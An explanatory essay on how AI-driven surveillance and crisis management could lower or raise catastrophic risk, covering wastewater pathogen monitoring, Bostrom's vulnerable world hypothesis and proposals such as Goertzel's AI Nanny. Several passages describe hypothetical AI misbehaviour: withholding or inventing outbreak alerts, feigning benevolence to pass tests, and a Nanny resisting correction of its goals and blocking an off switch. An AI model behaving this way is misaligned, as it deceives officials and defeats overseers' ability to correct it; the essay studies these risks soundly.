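# Advanced AI, surveillance and crisis management: how they could lower or raise catastrophic risk

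## The question and the concepts it needs

Governments may use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for surveillance and crisis management, and people who study catastrophic risk disagree about whether that would make the world safer. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that devastates civilisation. The philosopher Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, sets the threshold at the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. Some writers think that civilisation will survive cheap and very destructive technologies only if somebody can detect threats and stop them in time, and that AI could make this possible. Others fear that the same systems could keep a dictator in power permanently, lead a nuclear-armed state to believe that its rival is about to disarm it, or leave an AI with its own aims in control of the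 warning systems.

### An outbreak that nobody has noticed yet

Suppose somebody alters a virus so that people who catch it feel well for months, then releases it in a large city. The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research group that looks for new pathogens in sewage, calls this a "stealth" pathogen and gives the example of a faster-spreading HIV. Hospitals notice nothing, because nobody is ill. Laboratory tests don't help much either, because most look for specific pathogens (Cooke, *Preparing for the unknown*) and no one has a test for this one.

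But infected people shed the virus into the sewers. A laboratory takes a sample from the treatment plant and reads all the genetic material in it, so nobody has to decide beforehand what to look for (biologists call this metagenomic sequencing). Software searches the results for fragments in which part of a known virus's sequence is joined directly to a sequence that does not belong there, and it finds the same join twice. A worried analyst calls the health ministry, which gains months of warning.

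Most of the parts exist. Kaufman (2026) recounts in *Transcript* that the man who runs the project found the idea at the top of an online list of things that might reduce catastrophic biological risk. It has since grown into a working system. The Nucleic Acid Observatory's *Detecting genetically engineered viruses* describes a test of an early version of the software on 35 billion read pairs from wastewater (a read pair is two short sequences from the ends of one fragment). The software raised 14 alerts. Thirteen were false alarms that a person could dismiss quickly, and the other was a real engineered sequence, derived from HIV and already known to biologists. The software can therefore recognise genetic engineering, but the number of alerts does not show how much it missed.

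For now, the analyst has few alerts to review. The group, now called SecureBio Detection, typically sequences about a billion read pairs per sample, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. At the trial's rate, that would produce one alert for every two or three samples. A world network that took a thousand samples a week would produce some 400 alerts a week, nearly all of them false alarms, and someone would soon propose automating their review too. In March 2026 SecureBio was already automating the earlier stages, from data import to the reports for its partners, and wanted the whole process to run "without any human intervention".

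A government that is afraid of its own citizens could use the same equipment to monitor them. Dozens of countries have wastewater programmes, and the method picks up chemicals as well as pathogens, as Barron describes in *Scaling wastewater surveillance for global biosecurity*. According to *Synthetic Wastewater Epidemiology Data Generation using Patterns-of-Life Simulation* (2026), researchers also use it to infer a population's behaviour and exposures, and during the Covid-19 pandemic they located hotspots at scales from cities down to campuses and residences. Samples taken from the drain of one apartment block, instead of a treatment plant, describe a few hundred people.

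That still does not identify a dissident, but the follow-up investigation can. To find out who released the virus, investigators want to know who was in the building that week and whom they met afterwards. They combine phone locations, door-camera footage and purchase records, which AI makes easy. A search for everyone who passed three addresses on a Tuesday works equally well whether the addresses belong to a laboratory supplier, a flat and a post office, or to people organising a strike. A regime that can always find its opponents this early might achieve lock-in, in which a political or moral order becomes so secure that hardly anything can change it for a very long time.

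The same system could also mislead a well-meaning government. Ministers read a summary of the genetic data, and whoever or whatever writes it could invent an outbreak, leave one out, or falsely blame a real one on a neighbouring country. Their advisers may not notice, because people tend to trust a machine's advice over other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias.

### Sensing, judging, acting

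Sewage monitoring involves three jobs: sensing (the sampler and the sequencing machine), judging (the software, then the analyst) and acting (the telephone call and whatever the ministry does next). Advanced AI changes each job in a different way.

AI changes sensing mainly by reducing the human attention needed to examine data. Cameras and sequencing machines were already cheap enough to produce far more data than people could look at. A person who read one pair per second, without sleep, would need about 1,100 years to get through those 35 billion. Ordinary software can sift through them because what it looks for has a precise description. It could never do the same for conversations, gestures or the meaning of someone's letters, but AI can. In Bostrom's imagined "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI algorithms classify the wearer's hand movements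 and surroundings, and human officers see only the feeds that the algorithms mark as suspicious.

AI makes judging faster and more uniform. An analyst may need a day to decide whether an odd sequence is contamination, legitimate research or an attack. AI agents may come to do this in minutes, at any hour. Researchers have begun to test them on such work with *BioSecBench-Surveillance* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in the genomic surveillance of pathogens. Methodical people worry more about the uniformity than the speed, because fifty copies of one model may all make the same mistake at once, whereas fifty analysts make different mistakes and catch some of each other's.

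AI can act on a large scale. One system could refuse suspicious orders at every DNA supplier, warn every hospital and close every railway station, without first persuading several thousand people to cooperate. This becomes dangerous when AI also judges whether to act, because the pause in which a human could have objected disappears. Whether there is time for that pause depends on the hazard. A virus that spreads silently over months leaves plenty of time for a second opinion, but a warning of incoming missiles leaves only minutes. The temptation to automate is strongest in the missile case, and a false positive would also do the most harm there.

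### Four activities that people run together

Surveillance is the continuous observation of people, whether or not anyone suspects them of anything. An example of surveillance alone is a station's cameras recording every passenger, with nobody watching the footage unless a crime is discovered.

Targeted monitoring means observing particular hazards, such as pathogens, materials, weapons or computing facilities, rather than whole populations. Examples include counting the fuel rods at a reactor and testing samples from a sewage treatment plant for pathogens, even though epidemiologists call the latter "wastewater surveillance".

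Preventive policing is finding and stopping a destructive act before it happens. If a woman tells the police that her brother is building a bomb and they arrest him that evening, they have prevented an attack without watching anyone continuously. Crisis management covers warning, assessment, decision, communication and response once a dangerous event has begun or seems imminent. Two presidents can manage a crisis without cameras by telephoning each other after a stray missile crosses a border.

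Keeping these apart matters because people often use an argument for one to support another. The 14 alerts, for example, are evidence about software that monitors sewage, but not about software that reads citizens' messages. Bostrom himself notes that more targeted measures give partial protection, such as background checks on staff in some biological laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely watched companies.

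Targeted monitoring can also be dangerous. A rival's submarines and mobile missiles are among the hazards a state would most like to observe. If AI made them easy to find, the rival could lose its second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after an enemy has attacked first. That would damage crisis stability, the condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. This might be the worst of the cases discussed here, even though it involves no loss of citizens' privacy.

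### Aligned with whom?

An aligned AI reliably does what some named party intends. People often leave out the party, and then the word tells you very little.

If an AI read the alerts in the health ministry example, and the minister wanted to withhold one until after the election, the AI could not be aligned with everybody. Withholding the alert would align it with the minister but appall the public. Publishing the alert might serve people at large, but the AI would be overruling its operator, and a government has good reason to be nervous about software that does so whenever it disagrees.

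Earlier writers chose different parties, mostly without dwelling on the choice. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, wanted "Friendly AI", whose benevolent motivations stay stable as it improves itself. They had humanity in mind, but saw a difficulty even with that choice, since an AI with the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, would give his AI a strong inhibition against anything that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew of it in advance. This answer is more definite, but it offers little protection to dissidents, who are usually a minority.

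### Error, misuse and misalignment

Suppose now that the AI reads the alert and the ministry never hears about it. People die who need not have. What went wrong?

The AI may have been trying to do its job and made an error, dismissing the fourteenth alert because it looked much like the thirteen harmless ones it had already dismissed. Or this may have been misuse, which is harm that people do through an AI that obeys them. In that case, the AI kept quiet because the minister told it to. The remaining possibility is misalignment, which means that an AI pursues aims its developers and operators did not intend. A misaligned AI would have withheld the alert because it interfered with those aims.

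Error, misuse and misalignment look identical from the outside but need very different repairs. Better accuracy fixes error. It makes misuse worse, because a ruler who wants to hunt strikers benefits from accurate software as much as an epidemiologist does. It may do nothing about misalignment, or may make a dangerous system more capable. A laboratory can measure error fairly well by slipping known engineered sequences into the samples and counting how many the AI reports. That test can't predict what a minister will order next year, and a misaligned AI could pass it, since Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that unsafe systems might imitate benevolence until they became powerful. On their account, such an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone, because it had other uses for the resources that people need.

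The evidence for error, misuse and misalignment is also uneven. Errors are routine, and the press covers cases of misuse. For example, *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that Anthropic, an AI company, had disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its model Claude for help in enhancing pathogens or toxins. These users are would-be attackers and the minister is a ruler, but all of them are using an obedient tool, or trying to. The case for catastrophic misalignment so far rests mainly on argument.

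*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* summarises another way of dividing up the field, Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 taxonomy, which sorts dangers mainly by whether they arise before or after the AI is deployed and whether the cause is inside or outside the system. This is useful to an engineer deciding when to intervene. For monitoring and crisis systems, it matters more whose intention the harm served, if anyone's.

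### Where the idea came from

The hope that AI might protect humanity from its other inventions predates any system that could do so. In 2002, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting because they can help in "reducing a broad range of threats". The forum essay *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* quotes this passage.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, treated the hope that AI could help with other risks as a question of which technology comes first. Humanity could call on a friendly AI for help with nanotechnology if it solved AI first, but it would still have to face AI if it survived nanotechnology first. The draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) had also warned that mistakenly believing an AI will be friendly leads to catastrophe, whereas not knowing how to build a friendly AI need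 not be deadly as long as the builders know that they don't know.

Goertzel added surveillance by proposing an "AI Nanny" that would be only somewhat smarter than humans. It would be connected to worldwide surveillance systems and would hold dangerous technologies in check for up to 200 years while people worked out what to do next. A journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), followed.

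By 2019 Bostrom was giving AI a much smaller role. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition, in which preventive policing and global governance are limited and people's motives differ widely. Those motives include those of the "apocalyptic residual", the few actors who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. He left open whether the hypothesis is true. In the panopticon he describes, AI labels video, and human officers and governments do the rest.

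Over those years, the AI in the proposals became less clever and the people around it became more important. Misalignment is the obvious danger if a superintelligence is in charge, but if police are using a video classifier, the obvious danger is that they will misuse it.

By late 2026, the technology on both sides of the opening case had advanced. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense judges in *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* that large language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the process of engineering a pathogen. A start-up called Radical Numerics claims that its model can identify both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a Wired story listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*.

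## The argument that civilisation may need far more monitoring

The best-known argument for watching everybody all the time concerns inventions that nobody has made yet. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than special care.

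### A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes atomic bombs possible. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Nick Bostrom imagines a different history in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a metal object between two sheets of glass.

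In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard wants to keep his discovery secret, but he can't persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret. If he convinces the president, the government can close the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists will wonder what was so dangerous, and some will work it out. After the first cities burn, the government confiscates glass and batteries, raids homes and pays informants. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb any more.

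*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023), working notes by a scientist who once worked on quantum computing, estimates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost about $50,000 as wholesale electricity. Energy would therefore not have been the obstacle to building nuclear weapons. The world was protected because fissile material happened to be hard to make.

The vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this story. It is a conditional: devastation at some point becomes "extremely likely" if technology keeps developing and civilisation does not "sufficiently" exit the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

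- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, especially when states think their vital security is at stake.
- Motives vary as widely as human motives do now. Many actors want money, power or comfort, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

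Today's world fits the description, since even well-run countries have murders. But a vulnerable world is not necessarily doomed. It can leave the condition in time, or a later invention can close the vulnerability by making protection affordable.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom calls the easy bomb a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably end within a few years. Surveillance matters most for this type of vulnerability because threats of punishment do not stop people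 who accept their own destruction, so the police have to find them while they are still preparing.

In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors can cause devastation and have an incentive to do it. The main example is a "safe first strike", where whichever nuclear state attacks first survives. A race to build superintelligent AI could be similar, if the leading developer has to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing to somebody less careful. Domestic surveillance doesn't remove a government's own incentive to attack. Bostrom thinks it may make this type of vulnerability worse, since the bloodiest wars between states have depended on their ability to tax, conscript and persuade their populations. Better monitoring might also make arms treaties easier to verify, but without a reliable way of settling international disputes, he finds it just as plausible that the net effect would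 be harmful as that it would be beneficial.

In Type-2b, a great many actors each do slight damage for ordinary reasons. The example is a "worse global warming", in which the climate is so sensitive that emissions raise temperatures by 15 or 20 degrees instead of about three. Governments would rarely need to watch individuals to prevent this, because emissions take time to accumulate, polluters can pay afterwards, and a few cheats are tolerable. States would still have to agree on the rules, and surveillance doesn't help with that. Surveillance might become important if an invention made organised crime much easier to expand.

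The remaining type, Type-0, is an accident that nobody foresees. In 1954 American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two kinds of lithium in it would not contribute. Some years earlier, physicists had calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, and that calculation was right. Bostrom's clearest example of Type-0 is a physics experiment that unexpectedly converts the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists consider the chance negligible, but their analysis could contain a hidden mistake. Surveillance would be almost useless, because the police would see respected scientists doing what they had announced. More checking could help, unless a less careful laboratory ran the experiment anyway.

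The case for monitoring individuals therefore rests largely on Type-1 vulnerabilities. Someone who worries mainly about nuclear war or climate change can accept the hypothesis and still see little reason to monitor individuals more closely.

### From vulnerability to surveillance

Bostrom does not number his premises, but his reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. If technological development continues, it may produce a technology that devastates civilisation by default.
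2. Humanity could respond in four general ways: restrict technology, change people's motives, create extremely effective preventive policing, or create effective global governance.
3. Nobody can restrict technology broadly enough, and success would itself be a disaster.
4. Nobody can change motives thoroughly enough.
5. General protection therefore requires both much stronger policing and much stronger global governance.
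6. Both take years to build, and a dangerous invention may give far less warning.
7. So there is a reason to build them before a specific threat comes into view.

Policing and governance are both necessary because each alone would leave some risks unaddressed. If one person could kill billions with a pathogen, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger every other country, even if it refused out of respect for a constitutional right to privacy. Somebody would have to make that country comply. Under the hypothesis, a dominant superpower could do this by force, and Bostrom acknowledges that the argument does not require fully legitimate means. Many readers will find this the least attractive part of the argument, but it follows quite directly from the premises.

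Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* reaches a much weaker conclusion than its reputation suggests. *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, an article about his TED talk in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, quotes him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance". He calls the hypothesis an open question, although he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He gives no overall verdict on surveillance, but claims that the hypothesis provides one considerable reason in its favour, whose strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He writes little about the drawbacks of surveillance and warns readers not to conclude that they are small.

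His argument also supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everybody strongly condemns. A government would need a different argument to justify monitoring petty theft or unpopular opinions.

### Is there a black ball?

Nobody has shown that Bostrom's hypothesis is true. Nielsen calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its extinction nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as they are. The two hypotheses are not exact opposites, because an invention that killed a quarter of humanity and spared the rest would satisfy Bostrom's hypothesis without refuting the friendly one.

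Nielsen argues that a world can survive for a long time without being friendly, because a simple arrangement of ordinary matter that could wreck the planet may never have occurred by accident. Natural processes produce arrangements at random and get through only a tiny fraction of them, whereas a person who understands the physics can look for the dangerous one. He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands of magnesium, each grain protected by a thin coating. Its inhabitants have never seen fire and have good reason to believe their world is friendly. Then a chemist makes a little oxygen and a strong spark, the magnesium burns hot enough to release more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire spreads across the planet.

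A real expert, Admiral William Leahy, made a similar mistake. He had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's weapons well, but he predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. Stories like these show that sincere confidence can be misplaced, but they don't help us estimate how likely a black ball is. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that the world is becoming more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance.

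Some of this disagreement may come from professional habit. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) suggests that physicists and chemists have a feeling, which many economists lack, for how much potential is hidden in matter, while economists understand scarcity better. He believes people will probably discover cheap "recipes for ruin" one day if institutions stay as they are, but admits he has not argued this in detail.

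It may be better to ask how vulnerable the world is at a given time than whether a black ball exists, as Nielsen (2026) prefers to do in *Which Future?*. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. Nielsen thinks bioengineering has now put world-changing destruction plausibly within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. That is a judgement, not a measurement, but asking about the degree of vulnerability is more useful for policy because a government can match its precautions to the danger without first deciding whether a black ball exists.

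### How many people would use it, and how many could?

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that no punishment would deter. That would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He has no survey to support this figure, but he can point to groups such as al-Qaeda and the Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo, which both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

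Critics reply that the residual includes very different kinds of people. A terrorist group that wants territory or prisoners may accept a bargain. People who want destruction for its own sake are harder to bargain with, but there are fewer of them, and they may be poorly organised. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both had money and followers, but neither came close to devastating civilisation. Either mass killing is harder than it seems in theory, or the people who want it are less competent than others fear, or existing precautions work fairly well.

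The risk depends heavily on how many people with murderous intentions are able to carry them out. Suppose that one in a hundred of those 8,000 people could get the skills and equipment, and that one in twenty of those succeeded. There would be four successes on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 98 per cent. If only one in ten thousand could get the skills and equipment, the average would fall to 0.04 and the chance of at least one to about 4 per cent, even though the number of people with murderous intentions would be the same. Nobody has measured any of these fractions.

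### What AI has changed so far

AI could raise the share of people who are able to cause a catastrophe. The most direct evidence about beginners comes from a randomised laboratory trial published in February 2026. In it, 153 novices worked either with or without help from language models, and the two groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome. This is evidence against the idea that chatbots had already turned novices into competent virologists, but a trial of that size could miss a modest benefit. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have repeated it with the much stronger models of 2026.

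Developers' own assessments are more worrying, but they concern different people. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. A well-resourced group is much closer to the five-person team with a year to spare than to the lone person with a battery and some glass. Such a team is already enough for a Type-1 vulnerability if the weapon is a sufficiently deadly pathogen.

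Capability ratings for cyberattacks have risen quickly. OpenAI, another AI company, treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cyber capability in February 2026, as a precaution. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level. Cyberattacks don't require a laboratory, so good advice is easier to act on than it is in biology. A developer's capability rating can't establish whether a cyberattack could devastate civilisation by Bostrom's standard.

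Safeguards stop many users from reaching these abilities, but only while the developer controls the model. Nielsen describes how a group led by the synthetic biologist Kevin Esvelt spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available language model to be far more helpful to somebody seeking pandemic agents. If stronger models can be retrained as cheaply, the number of capable attackers will depend heavily on which models companies release for anyone to download.

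### Leaving the ball in the urn

Bostrom rejects trying to prevent all dangerous inventions, because that would require ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere, and he counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He does favour selective restraint. For example, researchers could avoid laser isotope separation, which might make uranium enrichment cheaper and easier to hide, and work on detecting disease outbreaks instead. Even a short delay could help if a defence arrived in the meantime.

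In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, thinks that this argument gives up on restraint too early. He objects that the urn metaphor makes invention look like blind chance. A car may look too complicated for its owner to understand, but a good mechanic knows what each part does and which parts are likely to fail. He wants researchers to map possible technologies in a similar way, so that they can identify the black balls and avoid drawing them.

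The proposal would reduce the need to watch people, if it worked. But a good map of undiscovered weapons would be a valuable target for theft, and Bostrom notes that assessing risks can increase them by spreading dangerous information. Every country with capable laboratories would also have to avoid the marked areas, so the problem of global governance would remain. Some areas are also hard to avoid. Nielsen points out that gene therapy requires understanding how viruses evade the immune system, and that the same knowledge could make a virus more dangerous.

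### Changing motives, for better or worse

Changing what people want seems more humane than watching them. Bostrom thinks it could help with Type-2a vulnerabilities, where a few states would only have to regard one another as Finland and Sweden do. He expects it to help much less with Type-1 vulnerabilities, estimating that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut that risk by only 5 or 10 per cent.

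The reason is that a catastrophe could require many attackers or very few. Killing 15 per cent of eight billion people would take about 1,200 successful attackers if each could kill a million, 12 if each could kill a hundred million, and two if each could kill a billion. Nobody knows which kind of technology will turn up, so he treats each tenfold step in the number of attackers needed as roughly equally likely. The chance that *R* willing and able people are enough to cause a catastrophe then grows with the logarithm of *R*, and halving their number removes a share of the risk equal to log 2 / log *R*. For 8,000 people that is about 8 per cent.

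Under the formula, a reduction of 5 to 10 per cent depends on the assumption that somewhere between a thousand and a million people are both willing and able. If there were only ten, halving their number would cut the risk by 30 per cent, and persuading people not to become mass murderers would look much more worthwhile.

The same calculation bears on Ćirković's other objection, that surveillance could create the people it is meant to catch. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade the Earth years after Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. More surveillance could then produce more radicals, who would make the world more vulnerable and give governments a reason for still more surveillance.

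He cites a novel and gives no figures for how often this happens. The idea is still worth taking seriously, and its importance depends on how many dangerous people there already are. On Bostrom's assumptions, a tenfold increase would raise the risk by only about a quarter if there are 8,000 of them now, but would double it if there are ten. So a critic who believes that very few people want mass destruction should worry more about creating others who do, and should also expect more from deradicalisation.

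### Can defence catch up?

The four responses leave out a fifth, which is to protect people from the weapon. Cheap vaccines, better masks and clean indoor air could make an engineered virus much less dangerous without more surveillance. Bostrom allows for this when he says that a vulnerability can close, and he wants more work on protective technology. But he doubts that it is a general solution, because some destructive technologies may keep their advantage over any defence.

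Fire safety is an encouraging precedent. Nielsen observes that societies manage fire with better building materials, fire codes and alarms, rather than by trying to make matches safe. In 2014 the United States spent more than $300 billion on fire safety. Nielsen also repeats a half-joking comparison, which he credits to Carl Shulman, that space in a high-security biological laboratory costs at most a small multiple of the price of San Francisco property. A rich society that was frightened enough could probably afford to protect its buildings against disease.

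Getting the protection in place may be the hard part. An attacker needs to succeed only once, in one place, while a vaccine or an air filter has to reach people everywhere before the attack. Nielsen thinks that new threats often call for responses across a whole society, and that institutions deliver these more slowly than technology produces discoveries. If AI accelerates discovery while parliaments and building inspectors stay as slow as before, the gap widens. He supports this with argument and examples, but has no data comparing the two speeds. AI might also speed up vaccine design or manufacturing, which would narrow the gap.

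Some threats might defeat any defence. Nielsen calls these "dominant" recipes for ruin and gives the extreme example of a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface. He considers that implausible but takes self-replicating machines more seriously, because if they were easy to make, the only protection might be never to develop them.

### Watching a few things instead of everyone

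Nuclear weapons show that targeted measures can help limit the spread of a dangerous technology without surveillance of every physicist. The knowledge behind the weapons has spread widely, yet only nine states have them, and Bostrom knows of no non-state group believed to have possessed one. Treaties and other efforts against proliferation helped, and they could focus on fissile material, which every bomb needs.

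In biology, governments can similarly vet laboratory staff, track important equipment and require suppliers to identify their customers. If a new technique needs rare skills for its first few years, careful hiring in laboratories with those skills could allow time to develop other defences. Existing controls have gaps, though. The United States assesses people who work with dangerous pathogens, but a determined person can look for a country with laxer rules. Regulators have also concentrated on samples of microbes, while information and technology increasingly pose the greater danger.

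Bostrom himself suggests starting with measures of this kind. He and his critics differ mainly over whether they will always be enough. They work when an attack depends on something scarce that inspectors can find, and fail when the ingredients are common household items. Critics who want to rely on them have to believe that every dangerous invention will require something scarce and detectable, while supporters of universal surveillance have to believe both that at least one will not and that watching people would stop it.

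### Why waiting might be too late

Bostrom doubts that humanity would react in time if it relied on targeted measures now and added surveillance only once a black ball appeared. During the Cold War everyone could see the nuclear danger, yet the two superpowers built their arsenals up to some 70,000 warheads. The world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear arms, and decades of negotiation brought only limited disarmament. Governments did deal with ozone depletion through the Montreal Protocol, but the incentives to cheat might be much stronger with a black ball.

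Surveillance systems also take years to build, and governments need more time to win political support for them. They might have much less warning of a dangerous discovery. A respected laboratory might publish an apparently harmless result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it for mass destruction. The police would then have hours or days to respond. There might be no usable warning at all if people denied the danger or officials could not explain it without revealing the method.

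This is a reason to have the equipment ready, though not necessarily to use it. Bostrom considers building a system and leaving it mostly switched off, which has its own dangers. He adds that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. That is a fair point, but it assumes a government would stop at the careful version.

Building the system in advance also has limits when nobody knows what the threat will be. Before the blogger posts, cameras can't pick out the dangerous activity because the software hasn't been set up to recognise it. Officials would have to describe the activity, update the system and find everyone who had already started, within the same few days. Even a finished system might fail if the materials were common and the preparations looked like cooking or repairing a radio.

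Fissile material is so hard to produce that a state needs a large, slow programme to make a bomb. This difficulty provides warning time and, by giving inspectors something to look for, makes targeted control more feasible. A weapon made from ordinary materials would offer neither advantage.

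## Whether an aligned superhuman AI would lower total risk

Optimists about superhuman AI think it could respond to a dangerous discovery far faster than officials and police could. They expect it to work out what someone could build from the published result, recognise preparations to build it without being told what to look for, and design a countermeasure within hours.

The hope that an aligned superhuman AI would lower total risk is most persuasive if the AI is far better than people at science, planning and negotiation, and is aligned with people at large rather than with one government. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that such an AI could advise leaders on the consequences of world-scale decisions, help states avoid war, and counter new bioweapons. It could presumably also have caught the mistake about lithium that made the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear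 test far more powerful than predicted. Unlike police surveillance, it might help against every type of vulnerability, including ones nobody has thought of.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, reasons that an aligned superintelligence would not itself be a danger and would be powerful enough to remove every other danger. A system with both properties would lower total risk by definition. The open questions are whether people can build such a system, how dangerous the attempt would be, and how long the world can safely wait for a less dangerous attempt.

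### Nanny, police and supersingleton

Goertzel describes his AI Nanny as only somewhat smarter than humans, but then says the gap may be as large as the one between humans and apes. It would have surveillance feeds, control a huge force of robots, and be connected to factories, self-driving cars and home automation systems. Its programmed goals would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity. It would also have to avoid changing its own goals, give up control within 200 years, and block any technology that threatened its ability to do its job.

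The Nanny would give up control to a more intelligent AI, though, not to human governments. Somebody would have to make that successor safe, and the Nanny could refuse to hand over control to it. Goertzel admits that he has no idea what will happen after the 200 years, although his hopes include copies of himself gradually merging with powerful AIs.

The goals also conflict. If the builders found a mistake in them, the Nanny's inhibition against changing its goals would lead it to resist the correction. To address this, Goertzel adds a goal of being open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that the Nanny has misread its instructions, but he concedes that it might misread that goal too. The Nanny might also block an off switch, which is arguably a technology that threatens its work. People would have to trust the Nanny with physical force, everybody's data and the decision about when its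 rule should end.

In 2018 Alexey Turchin, who studies global catastrophic risks, proposed a more limited system because he thought Goertzel's Nanny would be too intelligent to control easily. His "AI police" would be a worldwide surveillance system built from narrow AI, meaning software that is good at particular tasks, such as predicting who is preparing an attack. It would look for terrorists and for anyone building a general AI without permission. People would not have to trust this software as much as a Nanny, because it has no long-term plans of its own, but they would have to trust its operators much more. Turchin expected the intelligence services of a nuclear superpower to gain a decisive advantage over other states first and then extend their control. Everyone else would have to trust those services, and rival powers would have to accept defeat without starting a war.

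The philosopher Émile Torres took the opposite view the same year. Torres argued that new technologies were giving small groups so much destructive power that states were losing the ability to enforce the law, so more surveillance by those states would not solve the problem. The only plausible solution Torres could see was a "supersingleton", a world order run by a friendly superintelligence and founded on a new social contract. "Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order. This solution requires trusting the AI to govern. A social contract normally leaves the governed some way to refuse, and it is hard to see how people could refuse a government so much cleverer than them.

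### Danger by the year and danger all at once

An AI overseer might prevent many disasters, but building it is dangerous too. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* makes it possible to compare these dangers by separating state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a dangerous condition and accumulates over time. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A step risk comes from moving into a new condition and generally doesn't grow with how long the move takes. The arrival of superintelligent AI is perhaps the clearest example, since it either goes well or doesn't.

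McAleese applied the distinction to AI using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Ord puts the risk per century at about 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, and about 1 in 10,000 each for natural pandemics and all other natural causes. Together these state risks come to roughly 0.003 per cent a year. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research would reduce that chance by about one percentage point. By these estimates, a year's delay removes about 300 times as much risk as it adds.

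But other inventions also carry step risks. Ord puts the risk over the century at 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen man-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other man-made ones. McAleese combines these into about 8 per cent, close to Ord's 10 per cent for AI. McAleese considers these other risks the best reason to hurry the development of superintelligence. Once humanity got through that dangerous transition, it would have help with the others instead of facing them alone. But hurrying also leaves less time for alignment research, and that could cancel the benefit. McAleese would rather slow down the other dangerous technologies, if that is possible.

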